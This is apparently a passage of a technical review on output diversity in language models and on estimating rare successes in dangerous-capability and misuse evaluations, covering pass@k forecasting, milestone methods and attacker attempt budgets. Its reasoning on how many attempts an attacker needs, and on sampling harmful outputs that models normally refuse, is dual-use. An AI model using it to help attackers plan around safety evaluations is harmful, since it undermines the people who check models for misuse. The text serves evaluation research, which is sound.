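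| Temperature | Favourite word | Nine other valid words | Invalid words | Diversity | Twenty valid words in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 98.0% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 0.11 | 80% |
| 1.2 | 87.7% | 2.5% | 9.8% | 0.12 | 13% |
| 1.5 | 45.3% | 4.1% | 50.5% | 0.16 | about 1 in a million |
| 2.0 | 8.1% | 2.3% | 89.6% | 0.28 | practically 0 |

Each invalid word is very unlikely, but there are so many that together they get most of the probability as the temperature rises. A user who can discard bad outputs would still gain from a higher temperature if the output were one word long, but the gain nearly disappears in longer outputs. If success in a twenty-word output requires one of the nine rarer words at one step and any valid word at the other nineteen, the chance of success is 0.73% at temperature 1, 0.79% at 1.1 and 0.36% at 1.2.

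Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that valid tokens rank above invalid ones, that probabilities fall geometrically down the ranking, and that the number of valid choices depends only on the position in the output. If m steps have at least two valid choices, then a model with validity of at least 1 − ε has diversity of at most

e^(−m·c(ε)),

where c(ε) approaches ln 2 as ε approaches 0. With near-perfect validity, the limit therefore roughly halves at each such step, and after ten steps it is about 0.1%. That can still be a lot of outputs. There are 10 billion sequences of ten digits, and 0.1% of them is 10 million, so the theorem alone doesn't show that a user will run out of alternatives.

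Developers often combine temperature with a cut-off that removes unlikely tokens. In the example above, keeping only the ten most likely words would remove every invalid one, and a very high temperature would then make the ten almost equally likely. Banayeeanzade and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, asking it for a random US state and keeping exactly as many tokens at each step as there were valid ones. They reached full validity and full diversity. Ordinary cut-offs did worse because they are set without knowledge of how many tokens are valid.

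In open-ended writing, keeping the right number of tokens isn't enough, because valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking. Banayeeanzade and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-35B's ranking at one step of a story, down to the 80,000th token. They completed the text after each candidate token and had a language model judge the result. Invalid tokens appeared near the top of the ranking, and valid ones appeared far down it. Any cut-off therefore admits errors or discards good continuations, and the losses multiply with each step. If a strict cut-off discards 20% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps, only 0.8^10, or 11%, remain reachable. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

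Another test restricted sampling in the first two steps to tokens judged valid. The average embedding distance between the resulting texts was 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cut-off and 0.25 with no cut-off. So the model's probabilities contain alternatives that standard sampling misses. But results for each method varied by 0.11 to 0.15, and embedding distance can reflect wording as well as ideas. These experiments also used stories and random choices, so they don't measure how often a rare solution to a hard problem is lost.

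For short answers, a user could avoid checking duplicates by trying the model's k most common distinct answers instead of k random samples. Dang and colleagues estimated that this would raise Gemma's pass@4 on grade-school maths from 67% to 83%. But finding the most common answers takes many samples, so the method mainly reduces the amount of checking.

### Asking for lists and plans

Prompting can produce variety without flattening the probabilities of every token. Zhang and colleagues proposed one such method, Verbalized Sampling, along with their account of raters' preference for typical text. The user asks the model for several responses and a probability for each, then draws from that list, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. Separate samples can all repeat the same joke, but a model writing a list of jokes has the earlier ones in its context.

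Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares lists requested with and without probabilities on simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities when asked plainly for all the answers and 78% when given the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Llama 8B covered 92% and 89%. Much of this difference seems to come from where the instruction was placed, because Verbalized Sampling was slightly better for GPT-4o and clearly better for Llama when both requests were in the system prompt. Neither result shows whether a list would include solutions to a hard problem that separate samples miss.

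The evidence for variety in method is better in programming. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (Wang, Cassano and colleagues, 2024) introduces PlanSearch, which has the model think of different approaches before it writes any code. The model first makes three to six observations about the problem. PlanSearch then takes every combination of up to two observations and asks the model for further observations based on each combination. The model turns the resulting combinations into plans in ordinary language, criticises each plan to produce an alternative, and writes a program for each one.

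The table shows the percentage of recent competitive programming problems solved.

| Model | Repeated sampling, pass@1 | Repeated sampling, pass@200 | PlanSearch, pass@200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.0 | 53.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4o | 41.3 | 60.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 41.4 | 53.2 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.3 | 55.6 | 77.0 |
| o1-mini | 69.5 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

PlanSearch often lowered pass@1, most noticeably for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that gained most at 200 attempts. When attempts are spread over more ideas, fewer of them use the best idea, but at least one is more likely to use a correct idea. Each attempt also takes more compute, though Wang and colleagues report that PlanSearch still does better at equal compute when enough is available.

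They also tested whether the idea behind a program matters more than the code. GPT-4o-mini wrote five short solution sketches for each of 75 problems, then 25 programs from each sketch. Grouping the programs by sketch moved the success rates towards 0% or 100%. Any grouping is expected to spread the rates somewhat, but this much spread suggests that success depended largely on the idea. If so, sampling more programs from a bad idea would mostly produce new versions of the same failure, while a new idea can lead to a correct solution.

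However, these are old models, and o1-mini barely improved. It was the only one trained to reason at length before answering, so it may already have been trying several plans within each attempt. It also solved 91% of the problems without PlanSearch, so it had little room to improve.

### Why assigning strategies didn't help in a maths competition

Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried a simpler way to vary the approach. The open model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each of the 50 olympiad-level problems in a maths competition, and a weighted vote chose the answer. When all eight attempts used the same prompt, the model solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. Nitarach then changed the prompt for some attempts, telling the model to start with small cases, work backwards or classify the problem first.

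One mixture used the original prompt for five of the eight attempts and another used it for three. Both scored 40, and an equal mixture of the four prompts scored 38. Each mixture had only one run, and all three scores are within one standard deviation of the average. These results support the conclusion that mixing strategies didn't help much, but not Nitarach's stronger claim that more diversity makes performance worse.

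The alternative strategies were probably weaker. When all eight attempts used the same alternative, the scores were 37 for small cases, 39 for working backwards and 36 for classification. The original prompt, which asked for exploration, planning and verification, also left the model free to use any of these strategies when they suited the problem. Nitarach argues that sampling at temperature 1 already provided enough variety. But the equal mixture also failed to help at temperature 0.5, where it scored 36 and the original prompt scored 38, so this may not be the main reason.

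Voting makes it harder for a mixture of strategies to succeed. Suppose the usual strategy always gives the same wrong answer to a problem, while working backwards succeeds half the time. If two of the eight attempts work backwards, there is a 75% chance that at least one is correct, but the six identical wrong answers will still win the vote. Someone who could recognise a correct answer would benefit from the mixture, but Nitarach's experiment didn't measure that benefit.

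The competition's organisers estimated that gpt-oss-120b would solve about 45.5 of the 50 problems at least once in 20 attempts, and about 49 in 100 attempts. Different strategies could therefore have added little to ordinary repeated sampling.

Nitarach also reports that the attempts' errors were negatively correlated, so diverse prompts had no correlation to remove. The correlation formula can't support this, because it gives −1/(N − 1) for any problem with N attempts, some right and some wrong. With eight attempts, the result is −0.143 no matter how the model behaves.

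The results of PlanSearch and this experiment are compatible. Wang and colleagues used observations about the particular problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, whereas Nitarach used general instructions and chose the answer by vote. A user who filters is closer to Wang and colleagues' setup, but the gain may be much smaller with a recent reasoning model than it was with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

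### Averaging early and late weights

Developers can try to keep variety in the model itself. To combine the higher pass@1 of late fine-tuned versions with the higher pass@k of early ones, Dang and colleagues averaged each weight in a late version with the corresponding weight in an early one:

w = ½w_early + ½w_late.

Averaging the early and late versions of a model needs no further training. For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the averaged model could beat the late version on pass@1 and the early version on pass@k, tested for k up to 32. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broader set of problems showed a similar improvement.

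Weight averaging worked better than a higher temperature in these experiments. On grade-school maths, sampling Gemma at temperature 1.5 made success rates more even across problems but lowered the average rate. Weight averaging also made the rates more even, but it raised the average. With further reinforcement learning, the averaged model improved with less data than either the early or the late version.

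A higher pass@32 is evidence that the model can find more correct solutions in a practical number of attempts, since more varied wording alone wouldn't raise the score. But 32 attempts are too few to show whether the averaged model keeps solutions that appear once in a thousand samples. Most of the evidence also comes from very small models, and Dang and colleagues caution that weight averaging may have other limitations at larger scale.

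### Changing the divergence penalty

The usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning does little to stop a model from abandoning a good solution. It averages over the trained model's outputs, so an output that has almost vanished contributes almost nothing. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, propose reversing the order:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y)).

This forward KL averages over the starting model's outputs. Suppose the starting model uses each of two correct methods half the time. If training reduces one of them to 1%, the usual penalty is 0.64 and the forward penalty is 1.61. At 0.1%, the usual penalty is only 0.69, while the forward penalty is 2.76. As the method disappears, the forward penalty grows without limit, but the usual penalty never exceeds 0.70.

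In their method, DPH-RL, the starting model first attempts every training problem eight times. For problems it nearly always solves, training only penalises departures from its correct solutions, while for the rest, training uses rewards with no penalty. Li and colleagues also tested the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, a more symmetric measure.

The table shows results in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained to write database queries. The training problems came from Bird, and Spider is a different set of problems. The single attempt uses temperature zero.

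| Training | Bird, single attempt | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, single attempt | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Usual KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| DPH-RL, JS, every problem in both groups | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

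The new penalties improved the single-attempt score but recovered only part of the lost pass@16. On Bird, the usual penalty did about as well at 16 attempts, so the advantage of forward KL is clearer on Spider. Putting every problem in both groups gave the best pass@16 after training but a lower single-attempt score.

The new JS penalty seems to account for most of the improvement. Separating the solved problems could have produced the gain without it, since Yuan and colleagues found that skipping such problems raises pass@256. But when Li and colleagues made the penalty very weak, pass@16 on Bird was only 68.1%, close to GRPO's result.

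The maths results depended on the model. On average across seven tests, mostly with 64 attempts, GRPO lowered Llama's score from 55.1% to 51.8%, while the JS version scored 54.2%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised the score from 65.4% to 67.7%, and the JS version scored 70.7%.

Li and colleagues also found that models trained with standard methods solved only about 85% of the database problems that the starting model had solved. Models trained with DPH-RL solved more of them, as well as some problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. The starting model may already have been able to solve those problems, since a model with a modest success rate can fail eight times in a row. DPH-RL's clearest benefit is preserving correct solutions the model already had. Zhou's base anchoring has a similar purpose.

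### Rewarding success in any of k attempts

*Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) argues against training directly for pass@k, even if users care about that metric. For a single problem, the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the training step, is the pass@1 gradient times k(1 − p)^(k−1), the multiplier from the previous section. The multiplier changes the size of the step but not its direction. For k = 8, it is about 7.5 when p = 0.01 and 0.06 when p = 0.5, so training for pass@k takes larger steps on problems the model seldom solves and very small ones on problems it usually solves. As with GRPO, a problem gives no signal when every attempt fails, and the multiplier can't change that.

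Yu is right that this objective gives no direct signal on problems the model never solves. But Yu's claim that the average gradients for pass@k and pass@1 always point in the same direction doesn't follow. The multiplier differs between problems, so the two averages can point in different directions when the problems share model weights.

In the previous section's example, strategy A solves 80% of tasks and strategy B solves the other 20%. Training for pass@1 leads the model to always use A, so it solves 80% of tasks however many attempts it makes. The best mixture for pass@8 uses A about 55% of the time, which lowers pass@1 to 53% but raises pass@8 to 99.7%.

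In this example, training for pass@k keeps both strategies reachable, but it can't create a third. Yu's paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how large either effect is. Plyusov and colleagues gave less weight to mostly solved problems and raised pass@256, which suggests that reweighting can preserve useful solutions. For problems the model can't solve, a developer needs another source of successful attempts, such as a curriculum with help from a teacher.

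### Training one model to play several roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) presents MoDA, a method that trains a model to give different answers under numbered roles. The only added instruction is "You are role 1", or another number up to six. During training, the model answers each prompt once in every role, and a reward model scores each answer's quality. Answers above a quality threshold also earn a bonus for their embedding distance from the most similar of the other five answers. Users who want one ordinary answer can leave out the role.

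When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades, while the original Qwen3-8B named about 18. Giving the original model numbered roles without training produced much less variety. Training for diversity alone produced more, but accuracy collapsed when the model used the roles.

Average pass@1 on seven general tests rose from 62.9% to 73.2% with reasoning off and from 75.8% to 76.8% with it on. With reasoning on, however, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. Some gains may come from better formatting. Another model, GLM-4-9B, rose from 21.8% to 84.9% on the same maths test after training on only 10,000 general prompts, which is hard to explain by better mathematical ability alone.

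MoDA also had the highest average pass@5 and pass@10 among the methods compared. Five of the seven tests have a fixed set of answer options, so ten varied guesses would often include the right one. These results are weak evidence about success over hundreds of attempts at a hard problem.

The diversity bonus doesn't distinguish between a different method and a different topic or wording. In one example, the user asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model gives *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples, while the trained model gives six different books, including *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *The Night Tiger* and *The Midnight Library*. The trained model's answers are more varied, but some may not fit the request, and four of the titles contain "night".

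*PRISM* (2026) applies a related idea to maths and code, using controlled sampling to expose several kinds of correct solution during reinforcement learning. This suits filtering better, because a rare method can earn a reward only if it appears among the training samples. Distinct roles could provide the same benefit if each learned a different solution method, but MoDA's bonus for embedding distance doesn't ensure that.

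## How can success over many attempts be estimated from few?

Suppose an evaluator runs a model twenty times on a dangerous task and it fails every time. The natural estimate of p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is zero. But if p were 13.9%, the model would still fail twenty times in a row 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the evaluator can't rule out a rate that high. After n failures and no successes, the upper limit on p is

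1 − 0.05^(1/n),

or about 3/n when n is large. It takes about 300 failures to bring the limit down to 1%.

Even a 1% limit is little comfort if an attacker can make 100 attempts:

| Failures, with no successes | Upper limit on p | Upper limit on the chance of success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 100% (rounded) |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
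| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

To show with 95% confidence that the chance of success within k attempts is at most 5%, the evaluator needs about 58 times k failures and no successes, because ln 0.05/ln 0.95 is 58.4. Few evaluators can make 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer.

All these limits apply only to the set-up the evaluator tested. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents' measured capability changes when evaluators raise the cap on computing power. Three hundred failures under a low cap are therefore weak evidence about p under a higher one.

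### Why more tasks can't replace more attempts

If the evaluator tests 50 tasks 20 times each and every run fails, the 1,000 failures limit the average p to 0.3%. This holds even if the tasks differ, because for a given average, 1,000 failures are most likely when all the tasks have the same p. But the limit for each task is still 13.9%. One task could have p = 13.9% and the other 49 could have p = 0, for an average of 0.28%. In that case, 100 attempts at the one task would almost certainly produce a success.

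A similar problem arises when some runs succeed. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that, except in special cases, n samples per task are enough to estimate average pass@k only up to k = n. If p is the chance that one attempt at a task succeeds, the success counts determine the averages across tasks of p, p² and so on up to p^n. For k above n, pass@k also depends on higher powers of p. Adding tasks makes the estimates of the first n averages more precise but doesn't reveal the averages of the higher powers.

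Two samples per task cannot distinguish two of the tests from the section on independent samples, the Beta(0.1, 0.9) test and the one where 18% of tasks have p = 0.55 and the rest have p = 0. Both tests give the same proportions of tasks with zero, one and two successes, but coverage after a thousand samples is 53% on the first and 18% on the second.

It is still possible to set rough limits. If half of a very large set of tasks remain unsolved after 10 samples each, the share unsolved after 100 samples is between about 0.1% (0.5^10) and 50%. It is lowest if all the tasks are equally hard, and highest if the unsolved tasks are impossible.

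The full set of success counts can narrow this range. Singh and Singh calculated how much narrower it becomes, using the 10,000 samples per task that Brown and colleagues had published. The table shows the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 samples, and the range an evaluator could infer for that share from 16 or 64 samples per task, given an unlimited supply of similar tasks.

| Tasks and model | Range from 16 samples | Range from 64 samples | Value from the full data |
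|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths, Llama-3-8B | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% | 6.7% |
| Competition maths, Llama-3-70B | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Grade-school maths, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| Competitive programming, Llama-3-70B | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

Sixty-four samples per task would be nearly enough here, but only because the calculation removes the noise from having few tasks. With about 140 programming tasks and 16 samples each, a deliberately simple 95% interval typically runs from almost 0% to 90%.

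### Fitting a curve or a distribution

Forecasts beyond n therefore need an assumption about how p varies. The most common method is to estimate pass@k for small k, plot it against k on logarithmic axes, and extend a straight line. This can give impossible results. If pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 30%, the line gives a pass@100 of 180%, although pass@k cannot exceed 100%.

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that such fits often predict rates above 100% on real data. They also note that ordinary regression assumes independent points with equal noise, but the estimates for different k come from the same samples and some are much noisier than others. The true curve may not be a power law, or may become one only at large k. For example, if the unsolved share after k attempts is 0.8/k + 0.1/k^0.1, it falls from 90%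 after one attempt to 16% after ten, mostly because of the first term. A power law through those two points predicts that 0.5% of tasks will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5.1%.

Kazdan and colleagues instead model the spread of p with a Beta distribution. If a task has b attempts, the probability of s successes is then

C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β).

They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, then calculate pass@k from the resulting distribution. A task with no successes is evidence of a low p, but it doesn't force the estimate to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues had previously grouped the estimated success rates into bins and fitted a Beta distribution to them, which put too much weight on rates near zero and made pass@k too low at large k.

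The other change is to spend more samples on hard tasks. Each new sample goes to the task with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the task with the fewest attempts. Whether an easy task has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 hardly affects pass@k at large k. For one simple estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the best number of samples for a task is proportional to

√(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)).

For pass@100, a task with p = 0.5% should get about 32 times as many samples as one with p = 5%. The evaluator doesn't know p in advance, so the rule allocates samples based on the successes so far.

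Kazdan and colleagues tested the method on recorded attempts at coding, maths and jailbreaking tasks, using 10,000 attempts per task as the reference. They forecast pass@k for k between 10 and 1,000 from a small part of the data. Their forecasts were generally the closest to the reference, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'. On the real data, they couldn't clearly isolate the benefit of choosing hard tasks. In simulations, choosing hard tasks helped most when a few very hard tasks were mixed with many easy ones, and hardly at all when most tasks were hard. It would therefore add little to a dangerous-capability test on which the model fails almost everything.

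The forecast also depends on the Beta distribution being roughly right, and more data won't fix a poor fit. When Singh and Singh fitted one to noise-free results from 64 samples per task, it predicted that Llama-3-70B would fail to solve 4.3% of the competition maths problems in 1,000 attempts, compared with about 3.0% in the full data. For grade-school maths it predicted 0.001%, compared with about 0.2%. The grade-school set had one very hard problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000, and every other problem had p above 20%. A smooth distribution that fits the easy problems assigns almost no probability to one that hard.

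Underestimates are more worrying for safety. On the competition maths and programming problems, the Beta forecast predicted that too many tasks would stay unsolved, so it underestimated what the model could do with more attempts. Kazdan and colleagues also note that 10,000 attempts per task are too few to check forecasts for success rates below 1 in 10,000.

### Forecasting from the largest probabilities

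A developer may also want to know whether any of users' many different requests will produce a harmful output. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this from a small set of requests by measuring the probability that each one produces the output. If the output is a specific text, this probability can be calculated from the model's token probabilities, so requests are informative even if the text never appears in a sample.

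Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest scores should often rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

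Suppose the top 1 in 100 requests has a probability of 10^−6 and the top 1 in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent's size has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and the method assumes it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The top 1 in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the top 1 in 100,000 about 1.7%.

Forecasts of misuse risk over 90,000 requests, made from a sample of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. When Jones and colleagues forecast the single highest probability, 72% of forecasts were that close across all the combinations of sample size and model they tried. The average error across those combinations was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the requests. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts,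 the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually good but occasionally very wrong. It underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

With only ten data points, the forecast is sensitive to which requests happen to be in the test. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed text, but a hard task may have countless correct solutions, and the evaluator may not know any of them. For such tasks, the evaluator has to estimate p by sampling.

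### Estimating one small probability directly

Some newer methods try to make that sampling more efficient. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws outputs from a model altered to produce harmful text more often and then corrects for the alteration. If the altered model produces a particular harmful output with probability 10% and the original does so with probability 0.001%, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a success.

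*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model. The method pauses partway through generating the outputs and spends more of the remaining budget on those that look most likely to reach the rare event. It then weights the outputs so that this uneven spending doesn't skew the estimate. The paper reports that the method is more efficient than ordinary sampling on safety-related tasks.

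Both methods need a good guide to where successes lie. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a perfect guide's score before the first token would already be the probability that the evaluator wants. Training a guide is also hard, because an event with probability μ appears about once in 1/μ ordinary runs. These methods seem best suited to outputs that a model can write but normally refuses to write. If the model can't do a task, there may be no altered version of it that succeeds often enough to learn from.

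### Milestones and expert choices

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues proposed two shortcuts for testing agents. The milestone method splits the task into stages, starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates. If an agent passes each of four stages 30% of the time, it should complete the whole task about 0.8% of the time. A hundred full runs would probably include at most one success, too few to estimate that rate well, but the rate for each stage could be measured fairly well with a hundred runs.

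Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the milestone method on ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o, using 100 full runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. When a full run had to pass every milestone in order, the measured success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on only one task. When only the final answer counted, the rate fell outside the interval on seven, and the method consistently underestimated success. Agents had found routes that skipped or reordered the milestones. The researchers chose tasks for their natural order, so the bias may be worse on open-ended work. They could only use tasks that agents solved often enough to measure in 100 runs, so the size of the bias for very rare successes is unknown.

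In the expert best-of-N method, the model proposes several next steps, ranked by the probability it gives them, and an expert picks the first one that would make progress. If the expert picks number i, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

1/(i(i + 1)).

This factor is one half even when the expert takes the model's first suggestion. An agent that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimate of (1/2)^10, or 0.1%, even if it always succeeded alone. The correct factor would compare the model's own chance of taking the step with its chance under the expert's selection. In the experiments, the estimates correlated only weakly with the measured success rates and were always too low.

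Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, study what milestones can establish when an agent never passes any of them. They reanalyse a task from Phuong and colleagues with four milestones and ten failures at each. At 97.5% confidence, those 40 failures are compatible with a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone. How much this matters depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

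- If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. The chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt.
- If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes. The limit is then only 10 attempts.

An agent that saves its files will often be closer to the second case. Even the limit of 10 assumes that the agent has no other route to the goal and never does better at a milestone in real use than from the prepared starting point. Højmark and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt the first assumption.

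### A tiny success rate or none

If a model has never solved a task, none of these methods can show whether its chance of success is tiny or effectively zero. In the data from Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 programming tasks. For each of these tasks, p could still be as high as 0.03% at 95% confidence, which would give a 26% chance of success in another 1,000 attempts. But p could also be a billion times lower, or the task's tests could be rejecting correct programs.

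Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that p is zero and that p is 1 in 10,000. A thousand failed attempts reduce the probability that p is 1 in 10,000 only from 50% to 47.5%. But an attacker with 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of success if p is 1 in 10,000, and no chance if it is zero. To distinguish the two, the evaluator needs many more attempts or another kind of evidence, such as whether the model can complete the hardest step when given the rest of the solution.

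## What does output diversity imply for estimates of misuse uplift?

An evaluator who reports that a model failed a dangerous task twenty times usually wants to conclude that it would give an attacker little help. That conclusion depends on four further claims:

1. The model would keep failing if someone repeated the same prompt.
2. It would also fail with other prompts, and so would other available versions of the model.
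3. The attacker can't get the same result from an easier task.
4. The attacker has no other way to do the part that the model can't do.

Low output diversity supports only the claim about repeating the same prompt. Suppose exactly one of two methods solves a task, and the evaluator thinks each is equally likely to be right. A collapsed model uses method A in 99% of attempts, while a varied model uses each method half the time. Before any testing, both models have a 50% chance of succeeding on an attempt. After one failure, the collapsed model's chance on the next attempt drops to about 2%, while the varied model's stays at 50%.

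However, the collapsed model's failure also makes it 99% likely that method B is the right one. A different prompt or model version that leads to B would then almost certainly succeed. The failure is therefore strong evidence that repeating this prompt won't work, but very weak evidence that the task is beyond the model.

A failed first attempt predicts further failure more strongly for some models than for others. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. According to OpenAI figures cited in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. So of the tasks it failed on the first attempt, it also failed 71% on all of the next three. If all the tasks had been equally hard, that figure would have been about 9%. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on the first attempt and 99.2% within four, so only 7%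 of its first failures lasted through three more attempts.

Although Sol's failures were good evidence about its own abilities, they were poor evidence about those of its successor, Astra. If both models had the same tasks, Astra solved at least 97% of those that Sol failed four times, because it left only 0.8% of all tasks unsolved. Irregular, a company that tests the cyber skills of AI models, reports a similar result outside benchmarks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra found and exploited several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had not identified.

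### How many attempts can a user check?

If producing a sample costs g and checking it costs c, a budget of B pays for B/(g + c) attempts. The table uses invented prices and assumes a budget of $10,000 and samples that cost $1 each.

| How the user checks an output | Cost per check | Attempts | Success rate needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program tests it automatically | almost nothing | 10,000 | 0.03% |
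| An expert reads it for half an hour | $50 | 196 | 1.5% |
| A laboratory tries it out | $2,000 | 4 | 53% |

When checks are expensive, cheaper samples barely help. Free samples would allow five laboratory trials instead of four.

Making many attempts is already affordable when a computer checks the results. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, describes about a thousand attempts to find software flaws, which cost less than $20,000 in total and found a bug that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. If only one of the thousand attempts found that bug, an evaluator who made a hundred attempts would have had a 90% chance of missing it.

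Which version of a model is more useful can also depend on how many attempts the user can check. In the training run by Yue and colleagues, the RLVR-trained model scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 10% for the base model, but with 256 attempts it scored 64%, compared with 69%. Someone who can run only a few laboratory trials would therefore do better with the trained model. Someone with an automatic check and one particular problem might do slightly better with the base model, despite its much lower pass@1 score.

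An evaluator would have made a smaller mistake, though, by choosing the wrong version than by stopping after one attempt. The two versions differed by 5 percentage points at 256 attempts, while pass@1 was 36 points below pass@256 for the trained model and 59 points below for the base model. Most users can't get the base version of a commercial model, so which version scores higher matters mainly when a developer releases the weights of both.

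The post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts whenever a real attacker could make them. It adds that this can be useful even when an attacker couldn't, because success over many attempts may indicate what models will soon be able to do. This fits the results on RLVR, which often makes occasional successes much more frequent, so if a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, its next version may solve it on the first.

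Advice on test design often leaves the number of attempts open. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model becomes dangerous once its attack code succeeds 10% of the time. At that rate, 29 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, so the threshold suits an attacker who can try a few dozen times but is too high for one who can try a thousand. The paper treats the number of runs as part of the wider risk assessment rather than the design of a single evaluation, but it suggests that a test can limit attempts to match the constraints an attacker would face.

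A well-equipped laboratory team can test many candidates at once. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the think tank CSIS, describes a project in which researchers used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked, or about 5%. At that rate, a team that could run only four tests would have had about a 20% chance of any success. The researchers used specially fine-tuned models and discarded weak candidates by computer before laboratory testing, so the 5% isn't the models' own success rate. Computer screening lets a skilled group use its few laboratory tests on better candidates, but a novice may not be able to do it.

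### One particular target or any of many

Clustered failures are a serious obstacle for a user who needs one particular task done, but they hardly hinder a user who can choose among many targets and needs to succeed on only one of them.

If a user makes k attempts at one target picked at random, the chance of at least one success is

1 − E[(1 − p)^k],

as before. If the user instead makes one attempt at each of k targets picked at random, it is

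1 − (1 − m)^k,

where m is the average of p. How p varies between targets no longer matters. The table applies both formulas to the three tests from the section on independent samples, which all have an average success rate of 10%.

| How p varies between targets | 20 attempts at one target | One attempt at each of 20 targets |
|---|---|---|
| Every target has p = 0.1 | 88% | 88% |
| p follows a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution | 31% | 88% |
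| A tenth of the targets have p = 1, the rest p = 0 | 10% | 88% |

For a user who can move from target to target, an evaluator should start with average pass@1 on a realistic set of targets. By that measure, an RLVR-trained model may be more dangerous than its base model even when checks are automatic. At the pass@1 scores from Yue and colleagues' run, one attempt at each of ten problems gives a 96% chance of at least one success with the trained model and 66% with the base model. For a user with a fixed target, the evaluator needs to know how many tasks have a success probability per attempt, p, close to zero.

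Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* reports that every model solved the same nine of ten challenges. Switching between these models would not have helped someone who needed to solve the tenth, though that failure would have mattered little to someone who could choose any of the ten.

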